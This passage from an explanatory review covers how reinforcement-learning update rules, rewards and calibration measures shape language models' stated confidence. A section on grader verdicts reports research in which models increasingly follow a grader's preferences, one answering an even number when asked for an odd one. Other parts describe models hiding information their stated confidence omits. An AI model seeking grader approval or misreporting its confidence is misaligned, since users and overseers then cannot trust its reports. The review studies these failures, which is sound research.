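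Meteorologists' skill scores have a similar defect, since they also make the scale of the payment depend on the outcomes. GRPO's division has the sensible purpose of stopping questions with large rewards from dominating training. In a mathematics problem with one right answer, dividing a group's rewards by a positive number changes how much the problem counts, but not which answers training favours. The division causes trouble when the outcome is random and the divisor depends on it.

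The bias should also be weaker when a model states confidence in its own answers. A large group of attempts at one problem usually contains both right and wrong answers, so the rewards for both are divided by the same spread. Small groups in which every attempt has the same result would still distort the balance. Damani and colleagues avoided the problem in their RLCR experiments by not dividing by the spread.

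### Distortions with more than two outcomes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with any number of outcomes. They fix the evidence available to the model and let the group become very large. The standard update then has the same direction as an honest update for a different set of probabilities:

effective probability of outcome k ∝ true probability of k / spread of the score when k happens

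The two sets agree only if the spread is the same for every outcome. By contrast, subtracting the group average does not change the direction of the average update, whatever the group size.

In an invented election with three candidates, half of the model's forecasts give them 55%, 25% and 20%, and the other half give 45%, 35% and 20%. The score is the Brier score summed over the candidates.

| Candidate | True chance | Spread of the score if this candidate wins | Effective probability |
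|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.08 | 33% |
| B | 30% | 0.12 | 13% |
| C | 20% | 0.02 | 53% |

The forecasts all agree about C, so their scores barely differ when C wins, and the division greatly magnifies these small differences. If the model occasionally produced other forecasts, the update would favour those that gave C too much probability. The extra probability goes to C rather than the favourite, so this isn't overconfidence in the favourite.

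The distortion can also flatten a forecast. If one of two outcomes has a true chance of 0.7 and forecasts for it cluster at 0.4, the effective odds are 0.7/0.3 × 0.4/0.6, which corresponds to a chance of 0.61. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) reports this kind of distortion for a different reward, a bonus for varied answers. In groups of four, training was predicted to settle at a probability of 0.686 with the division, compared with 0.875 without it. A trained model with 9 billion parameters settled at 0.695, within 0.01 of the prediction.

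In practice, Ye and colleagues saw the forecasts become too sharp. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search dated news articles and forecast events from a prediction market. They used either the Brier score or the log score as the reward, each with and without the division. Under either reward, the division made both scores worse as training went on, while the outcome the model rated most likely was right about as often. The division mostly harmed calibration and had little effect on the model's ability to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

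The full method, which leaves out the division, lowered the summed Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. Part of this improvement came from better searching, so the improvement does not measure the effect of the update rule alone.

Ye and colleagues also point out a small flaw that can make the reward itself improper. Programmers often set a minimum for the probabilities used in the log score so that one terrible forecast cannot produce an infinite penalty. If every probability below 0.001 counts as 0.001, a forecaster who believes an event has a chance of 0.0005 does slightly better by reporting zero, because her penalty is the same if the event happens and she gains a little if it doesn't. The effect is tiny here, but the theorem for the ideal log score no longer applies.

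### Staying close to the original model

Many training runs also penalize a model for moving away from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) dropped both this penalty and the division by the spread, because either would change the incentive that a proper score provides.

The effect of the KL penalty depends on its weight, β. Suppose the original model writes 90% ten times as often as 70%, and the true chance is 70%. The honest report of 70% has an expected Brier score 0.04 better than a report of 90%. The policy that best balances the score against the penalty multiplies the frequency of 70% relative to 90% by e^(0.04/β). With β = 0.1, the model would still write 90% almost seven times as often as 70%. With β = 0.001, the weight that Bereket and Leskovec used, the penalty makes almost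 no difference to the best policy.

Turtel and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, with five strictly proper rewards on about 7,000 questions about news events, each with a single real outcome. The ECE fell from 0.110 to 0.043 with the log score and to 0.057 with the Brier score, but only to 0.095 with a score called Beta(8,8). Beta(8,8) concentrates nearly all its penalties around 50%. Its formula penalizes a small error near 10% about 1,300 times less than the same error near 50%. Most of the events did not happen, so the model often needed to give low probabilities, where the reward was almost flat. The main comparison used one run per reward, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

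### Noisy outcomes and damaged reasoning

An update rule can be right on average and still fail because of noise. In the football experiment described earlier, training on single results made calibration worse. Singh and colleagues attributed this to noise and damage to the model's reasoning, both of which can occur without GRPO's division.

To reduce the noise, they rewarded forecasts against win rates from past games instead of single results. If the win rate is 70%, an honest 70% forecast always scores 0.01 more than a 60% forecast. With single results, it would score higher or lower by a much larger margin, depending on who won. The best forecast stays the same as long as the past games are representative.

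The reasoning suffers because GRPO and RLOO give every token in a response the same credit or blame. If a team wins by luck, training reinforces every argument, good or bad, in the responses that favoured it. Singh and colleagues found that the written arguments became incoherent. When a mask limited the update to the forecast itself, the forecast still followed from the reasoning.

The model that forecast without reasoning was better calibrated than a leading model without special training, but its Brier score was no better than that model's or that of a simple table of past win rates. This is roughly what one would expect from training on the win rates. Singh and colleagues attribute the betting market's slightly better score to live information about the game.

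Models can sometimes learn from single outcomes despite the noise, as Turtel and colleagues showed. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had also greatly improved the calibration of a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions, again without dividing by the spread. The football model was smaller, at 7 billion parameters. Its data also contained far fewer independent outcomes than plays, because all plays from the same game share one result. Either difference could explain the failure, and no experiment has separated their effects.

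### A smoother target for confidence

When a model states confidence in its own answers, several attempts at the same question provide a less noisy target. Ma and colleagues use this in a method called DCPO, short for decoupled calibration policy optimization. The model reasons, answers, and then writes its confidence. The reasoning and answer receive an ordinary correctness reward. The confidence receives

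reward = −|confidence − target|

where the target is a weighted average of the answer's own result, 1 or 0, and the share of the group's answers that were right. A mask applies each reward only to its own part of the text.

Ma and colleagues justify the separation with a short proof. If a model is overconfident, and its more confident responses are more often right, then making right responses more likely also raises its average confidence. Calibration requires the opposite, so the two goals pull the same parameters in opposite directions. The next table gives averages for Qwen3-8B over five sets of mathematics problems:

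| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO, target is the answer's own result | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| DCPO, target is the group's accuracy | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| DCPO without separate updates | 57.3% | 0.258 |

Separating the updates clearly helped both accuracy and calibration. But the method's theorem assumes a strictly proper rule, and the absolute error is not one. Suppose an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, the group is large, and the two parts of the target count equally. The target is then 0.85 if the answer is right and 0.35 if it is wrong:

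| Stated confidence | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.0525 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.0750 |

Under absolute error, the best report is 0.85, because the median of the target minimises absolute error and the honest report is the mean. Under squared error, which the mean minimises, the best report for the same target would be 0.70. If the target is only the answer's own result, absolute error is equivalent, apart from a constant, to the payment equal to the probability placed on the outcome, and the best report is 1. If the target is only the accuracy of a large group, the best report is close to the honest chance for an average answer to that question.

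Surprisingly, the variant with the clearly improper reward had an ECE of 0.138, below the 0.209 of the variant trained on group accuracy. ECE may be the wrong test here, because a model that reports only 0% or 100% has an ECE equal to the share of those reports that are wrong. Such a model can reach 0.138 by correctly judging about 86% of its answers. A model can therefore become better calibrated under an improper reward by learning to recognize its mistakes, without learning to report 70% when its answer has a 70% chance of being right. Group accuracy has a different weakness, since it gives a right and a wrong answer to the same question the same target.

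### Confidence in agents

An agent on a long task acts many times before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state, with every action, the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. The agent worked in text versions of household tasks, adventure games and online shopping. Every step was assigned the attempt's final result, and the reward included 1 minus the Brier score of the stated confidence.

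To prevent the confidence from collapsing to 0 or 1, Hathidara added a term w × 4c(1 − c), which is largest when the confidence c is 0.5. This protects the variety of reports, but it also makes the reward improper. If the true chance is p, the best report becomes

c = (p + 2w)/(1 + 4w)

With the weight of 0.1 used for the live agent, the best report is 64% when the true chance of success is 70%, and 14% when the attempt is certain to fail. On the household tasks, only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so the formula predicts an average report of about 18%. The trained agent's reports averaged 16%. Its ECE fell from 0.419 to 0.115, and the added term probably accounts for most of the remaining error. In another version, the term rewarded distance from the group's average confidence instead of closeness to 0.5, and the ECE was 0.054.

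These improvements are less impressive than they look, because an agent that wrote 6% at every step would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of about 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054. The first three steps of each attempt give better evidence. Among these steps, the 10% with the highest confidence led to success 49% of the time before training and 56% to 66% afterwards. The agents had mostly learned to recognize hard tasks earlier, rather than to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

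Hathidara did not train a live agent with the Brier score alone, so it is unclear whether the agent needed the extra term to prevent collapse. In a separate test on recorded shopping attempts, with a reward for ranking them correctly, the extra term at the same weight lowered the AUROC from 0.746 to 0.675. The choice of update rule mattered more. With a ranking reward and the extra term, RLOO reached AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.88 in two runs, while GRPO reached 0.61 and 0.68.

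PPO failed completely on this test, with an AUROC of 0.50 in every run. Its reward-predicting network began untrained, so the first fifteen or so updates were large and mostly noise. They left the agent giving a constant output, and because all its responses then received the same reward, it could learn nothing further. PPO had worked well for Bereket and Leskovec, so an update rule that is sound in principle can still fail in practice.

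### When a bad result counts against the payment

A miscalibrated model is evidence against a proper payment only if two conditions hold. First, the average update must follow the expected payment, and under standard GRPO it does not when chance decides the outcome. Second, the model must produce honest reports often enough during training for the payment to reward them. The Qwen3 models that Yaldiz and colleagues studied were already close to failing the second condition, because nearly every decision had a probability close to 1. The proof by Ye and colleagues likewise assumes that every report has some chance of appearing.

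Someone who thinks that models report what they are paid to report could count the division as part of the payment. Standard GRPO then pays improperly, and the models become overconfident as the theory predicts. The calculation above partly supports this reading, but it makes the theory much harder to use, because nobody could tell from the scoring rule alone what the model is being paid for. The effective payment depends on the algorithm and on the model's current forecasts, so it changes during training. This reading also weakens the comparison with a human forecaster, who would be paid the log score itself and would lose money by moving to 99% as GRPO pushes the model to do.

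The update rule can explain why some models trained with proper rewards still became overconfident, and in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments it explains nearly all of that overconfidence. It explains much less about the original calibration pattern, because correctness and preference rewards were not proper to begin with.

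## The view that calibrated reports need not be truthful

Suppose a developer trains a model with a strictly proper reward and an update rule that preserves it, and the model's stated confidence is perfectly calibrated. On the fourth view of the calibration pattern, this doesn't show that the model reports what it believes. The model may have information that its reports leave out, or it may report the chance of something other than what its users want to know.

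### Two groups of questions

Suppose a model answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions. It gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, and it can tell which are which. If it reports 70% every time, it is perfectly calibrated, like the forecaster who reported 50% every day, because it gets 70% of all the questions right. But a user who sees 70% beside every answer can't tell that half the answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have only a 50% chance.

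| Reports | ECE in the long run | Average ECE on 100 questions | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on easy questions, 50% on hard ones | 0 | 0.045 | 0.17 |
| 70% on every question | 0 | 0.033 | 0.21 |

The uniform report is off by 0.2 on every question, which adds 0.2², or 0.04, to its expected Brier score.

On a test of 100 questions, the honest reports look worse by ECE. Luck usually moves the number of right answers slightly away from the expected 45 in the easy group and 25 in the hard group, and the ECE of the honest reports adds up the sizes of both misses. The uniform report puts all the questions in one group, where a surplus of right answers on the easy questions can cancel a shortage on the hard ones. Cancelling can only reduce the total, so the uniform report never has a higher ECE than the honest ones.

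*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that every earlier known calibration measure has this defect. Replacing all of a forecaster's predictions with their average never raises the measured error. The effect is extreme if every prediction is different and the ECE compares each one with a single outcome. A forecaster who honestly reports chances between 1/3 and 2/3 then has an error of at least 1/3, however many forecasts she makes, while one who always says 50% can have an error close to zero.

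Sorting the predictions into groups reduces the problem but does not remove it. According to *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the error an honest forecaster gets by chance grows with the square root of the number of groups, so with ten groups it can be about three times that of a uniform report. In the paper's tests on image classifiers, the better predictors looked better or worse calibrated depending on whether the calculation used 5 groups or 2,000.

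A forecaster who sees each outcome before making her next prediction can cheat more deliberately. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence of rounds, each consisting of a coin toss, an event that never happens and an event that always happens. An honest forecaster reports 50%, 0% and 100%. The tosses rarely split exactly evenly, so her 50% forecasts usually show a small calibration error. A cheat can remove this error by also reporting 50% for the impossible event after heads, or for the certain event after tails. Exactly half of her 50% forecasts then come true, so she is perfectly calibrated, although she has lied once in every round. Her expected Brier scores add up to 0.50 per round, compared with 0.25 for the honest forecaster.

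Hartline and colleagues constructed a calibration measure without this incentive. It splits the predictions into two groups at a random threshold, squares the total miss in each group, and adds the squares. The expected result has one part from biased reports and another from luck, which the forecaster can't change. For 100 questions drawn at random from the easy and hard groups, the measure averages 0.0017 for the honest reports and 0.0021 for the uniform one. Lower is better, so the forecaster no longer gains by hiding information. But both figures shrink towards zero on longer tests, because both sets of reports are calibrated, so the forecaster gains little by revealing information on a long test.

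A language model also chooses the answers that it rates, so it can be perfectly calibrated by giving an absurd answer to every question and reporting 0%. Lu and colleagues address a related problem by adding a small penalty for wrong answers. If the chosen answer has probability q of being right, an honest report then has an expected error proportional to 1 − q², which is lowest for the answer most likely to be right. RLCR's correctness reward already has the same effect, since an honest report under RLCR has an expected reward of q².

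### Candidates for a model's belief

The two-group example assumes that the model can tell the questions apart. But to judge whether a real model is truthful, a researcher must first find out what it believes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) questions whether behaviour alone can show this, and requires an internal representation that plays the role of a belief and helps explain why the model succeeds.

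Researchers often look for a model's internal estimate with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict from the model's activations whether its answer is right. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared probes with stated confidence in models that forecast news events. Eternis-Forecaster, unlike the GLM models, had been trained for this task with reinforcement learning.

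| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The probe's better ECE is weak evidence of a hidden belief. When Eternis-Forecaster stated about 93% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time, and anyone with a record of its forecasts and outcomes could have corrected for this overconfidence. The probe was trained on such a record. Its AUROC was no higher than that of the stated confidence, so it was no better at picking out the forecasts that would come true.

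The result for GLM-4.5-Air is stronger evidence, because no rescaling of the stated numbers can raise their AUROC. The probe still led by 0.110 after the researchers removed responses whose reasoning had already given a probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, a similar check reduced the lead to 0.055, which could be due to chance. Sarfati and colleagues also repeated the DCPO training from the previous section. On competition mathematics, a probe on the resulting model had an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for the best measure of its outputs. Even after being trained to state calibrated confidence, the model apparently contained information about its mistakes that its outputs did not reveal.

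But information in the activations need not be a belief. Suppose long questions tend to be harder, and the activations encode each question's length. A probe could then predict errors from length, even if the model never used length to estimate whether its answers were correct.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) identifies one direction in Qwen2.5-7B's activations that tracks accuracy and another that tracks stated confidence. The directions are almost at right angles, so moving the activations along one hardly moves them along the other. Pushing the activations of Llama-3.1-8B along its confidence direction raised its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 86%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 18%. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains information about its accuracy but fails to express it in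 its stated confidence. Their intervention shows that the confidence direction affects the stated number, but not that the model uses the accuracy direction as a belief.

Agreement across repeated answers is another candidate measure of a model's belief, and the most common one in research on whether models express their confidence faithfully. It works poorly for a model rewarded for correct answers. The student described earlier thinks A has a 70% chance of being right, so she marks A every time. Her answers agree perfectly, so a researcher who used agreement to measure her belief would conclude that she was 100% confident and count an honest report of 70% as false.

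These candidates also differ from each other. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) estimated confidence in the same reasoning from hidden states, token probabilities and agreement between samples. On Humanity's Last Exam, QwQ-32B's average confidence was 0.82 by hidden states, 0.61 by token probabilities and 0.70 by agreement, while the model was right on 11% of the questions. DeepSeek-R1-8B expressed its confidence more faithfully than QwQ-32B when judged by hidden states (0.77 against 0.73), but slightly less faithfully when judged by agreement (0.66 against 0.67). Some of the differences come from scaling. For example, the token measure divides an average log-probability by 8 and caps the result at 1, so a different divisor would give a different estimate of what the model believes.

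A stated number might also be a truthful report of something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.13. For answer probabilities, the difference was only 0.02. When Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that the answer probabilities could explain, the remainder still predicted the choice but barely predicted correctness. If "90%" mainly reflects the model's willingness to give its answer, it may report that accurately and still mislead a user who reads it as the chance of being right.

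### Recalibrating a trained model from its base model

The base model's probabilities are a third candidate, and they have a practical use. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, let the trained model write an answer, then have its base model read the same text and take the average probability it gives to each token. They also tested a cheaper version, which never runs the base model on new questions. It uses a linear map that converts the trained model's final hidden states into approximations of the base model's. Neither version needs an answer key. The table gives the ECE on two sets of factual questions:

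| Model | TriviaQA, own probabilities | TriviaQA, base model | TriviaQA, linear map | SQuAD, own probabilities | SQuAD, base model | SQuAD, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The linear map does nearly as well as the base model, although its only input is the trained model's states. The base model's more moderate probabilities therefore seem to remain largely recoverable after further training. Those probabilities can be far from accurate too, as the SQuAD results show.

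"Kept but not reported" is sometimes too strong. On TriviaQA, a temperature fitted to labelled answers gave Llama's own probabilities a Brier score of 0.170, about the same as the base model's 0.172. Llama's outputs already contained the information but were too extreme. On MMLU, the fitted temperature gave 0.202, compared with 0.147 for the base model and 0.150 for the linear map, so the hidden states probably did hold information that the output probabilities had lost.

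Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, compared base and trained models layer by layer on multiple-choice questions. Where the two models chose the same answer, their intermediate predictions were similar, but the trained model was more confident at the end. Where they chose different answers, their predictions diverged sharply at some middle layer. The researchers used both patterns to choose one temperature for the trained model, again without an answer key. The ECE fell from 10.8% to 2.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.7% to 2.4% for Qwen2.5-14B. For the Qwen model, a temperature fitted to labelled answers reached 2.3%.

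When the models agree, the base model's probability can reasonably be seen as a less exaggerated version of the trained model's. But if they disagree, the trained model may have learned something, in which case the low probability the base model gives the new answer doesn't show what the trained model believes. So when the predictions diverge, Luo and colleagues match how steadily each model settles on its answer across the later layers, rather than matching the two probabilities directly.

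### Rewarding a match with internal confidence

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 30 models and found that stated confidence only weakly followed internal confidence from one question to the next. Instruction-tuned models often had larger gaps between the two. If researchers could agree on a measure of belief, they could reward models for reporting it.

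A common score for this kind of faithfulness is

faithfulness = 1 − average |expressed confidence − internal confidence|

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), a score of 0.5 means that a model's language is unrelated to its internal confidence, and a score of 1 means that the two match perfectly.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to raise a refined version of this score. The model states a confidence after each sentence, and the reward depends mainly on how closely these numbers match the agreement between its sampled answers. It also includes terms for correctness, ordinary calibration and format. The "metacognitive" part asks the model to predict what share of its confidences will match. If a response has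 better matches than average, the algorithm strengthens that part of its update by a factor of 1 + Z, where

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

Training on 2,000 factual questions raised average faithfulness over ten sets of questions from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. Training with the same reward but without the extra factor gave 0.77 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen. GPT-5 scored 0.61 with a prompt designed to help.

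This training clearly makes stated confidence follow agreement between samples, but a model can also improve the match by changing the agreement. If it always gives the same answer and states 100%, the match is perfect. The terms for correctness and calibration discourage this, but they also conflict with the main goal. A model that repeats the same mistake every time should state 100% to be faithful and something much lower to be calibrated. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff. With the metacognitive factor, agreement predicted correctness less well for Llama (a Brier score of 0.26, compared with 0.20 without it) but better for Qwen.

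### Paying for a grader's verdict

A proper payment elicits the probability of whatever label determines the payment. That label is whether the answer is right when a mathematics problem has a reliable answer key, but for an essay or a medical opinion it is often whether a grader approves.

Suppose a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the grader approves 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The chance of approval is

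0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.785

Under a strictly proper score based on the grader's verdict, the best report is 78.5%. If the developer then checks calibration with the same grader, the model will look perfectly calibrated.

The grader can also affect which answer the model gives. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and a 50% chance of approval, while B has a 30% chance of being right and an 80% chance of approval. If RLCR used the grader's verdicts, the expected reward would be 0.5², or 0.25, for A and 0.8², or 0.64, for B. The model would maximise its expected reward by giving B and stating 80%. This can happen even if the model doesn't know that a grader exists, because training on those verdicts rewards approval either way.

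A model that does reason about its grader could go further and change its reports whenever it learned something new about the grader's tastes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that training can encourage this. The promise-breaking test described earlier used two oppositely trained copies of each version of o3. The researchers used the same method to test coding styles on which the grader supposedly disagreed with another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership. The models increasingly followed the grader's preference as reinforcement training went on. When the researchers compared two parties other than the grader, the effect stayed fairly flat.

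In one hand-picked example, a user asked a late version for a random odd number, but a stray block of text showed that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on coding tasks. Its two copies differed by 86 percentage points in how often they used a given style, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. The researchers didn't ask for a probability in any of these tests, and the o3 versions had no safety training, so it is still a guess that such a model would report its chance of approval when a user asked for its chance of being right.

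### Forecasts that change the outcome

A grader's judgement may also depend on the stated confidence itself, as it did with the reward models of Leng and colleagues. The report then changes the outcome it predicts, so even a strictly proper scoring rule can give a false report a higher expected score than a truthful one.

Suppose the chance of approval is 60% if the model reports 60%, and each extra point of reported confidence raises that chance by s points. An honest report is one that is still accurate after the grader has seen it, which here means 60%. If the model reports r and the resulting chance is f, its expected Brier score is

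f(1 − f) + (r − f)²

The second term penalizes inaccuracy, as usual. But now the model can also lower the first term by moving f away from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

| Influence s | Honest report | Report with the best expected score | Chance of approval after that report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 63% | 61% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 80% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 100% | 80% |

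Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that when a report can influence the outcome, no strictly proper scoring rule always gives an honest report the best expected score, even when there is only one honest report. For a broad class of smooth relationships between report and outcome, the report with the best expected score is almost never honest.

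They also found a partial remedy for events with two outcomes. The size of the distortion depends on the bowl-shaped curve that Savage derived for each scoring rule. At the best report, provided it is not 0 or 1,

r − f = s × (slope of the curve at r) / (curvature at r)

With the Brier score and s = 0.4, this gives the 12-point gap between 80% and 68% in the table. A curve that bends sharply compared with its slope shrinks the gap, and e^(20r), for example, reduces it to 2 points. But that rule would penalize a small error near 90% about nine million times more than the same error near 10%, so a model would have little reason to be accurate about unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with more than two outcomes, no rule can make the distortion arbitrarily small.

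Even honest reports can be a problem. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would each be accurate once published. The expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer the 10% forecast to the 90% one, which would probably ruin the bank.

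The training method also affects whether reports are honest. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeatedly fitting forecasts to the outcomes of earlier ones, while treating those outcomes as given, leads to honest reports if the process converges. Pretraining on a fixed collection of text doesn't reward influence, because the model's predictions can't change the text. Policy-gradient training does reward influence when each sampled report is scored against an outcome that the report could have affected.

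### High resolution as evidence of truthfulness

Defenders of proper payments can reply that the uniform 70% report is exactly what these payments discourage. A strictly proper score favours using all the available information. For the Brier score, the long-run average separates into

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty is the score from always reporting the overall accuracy. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between answers with different reports. Calibration error here is the average squared gap between reports and accuracy. In the two-group example, uncertainty is 0.21, and resolution is 0.04 for the honest reports and 0 for the uniform report.

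A model cannot reach high resolution by luck on a long test, because its reports must separate good answers from bad ones. Suppose its beliefs are the true chances given everything it can tell about the questions. Any other reports based on the same information raise its expected Brier score by the average squared difference between report and belief. If the score is as low as that information allows, the reports must be close to the beliefs on nearly all the questions. Calibration with high resolution is therefore much better evidence of truthfulness than calibration alone. Lu and colleagues prove a related result, that truthful calibration measures never give the more informative of two calibrated predictors a higher expected error.

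Nobody knows the lowest score that a model's information allows, but other measurements of the same model provide a rough check. For example, the token probabilities of Damani and colleagues' correctness-trained model separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence did, so the model had information that its stated confidence left out. For Eternis-Forecaster, a probe's ranking was no better than that of the stated numbers. This is some evidence that the stated numbers left out little of the model's information, although a better probe might find more.

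A poor score does not show that a model is untruthful, since an honest model can have inaccurate beliefs. Rare misreports can also go undetected in an average score. If a model misreported its belief by 0.9 on one question in a thousand and was honest on the rest, its expected Brier score would rise by only 0.0008, which is less than the score typically varies by chance on a test of 10,000 questions.
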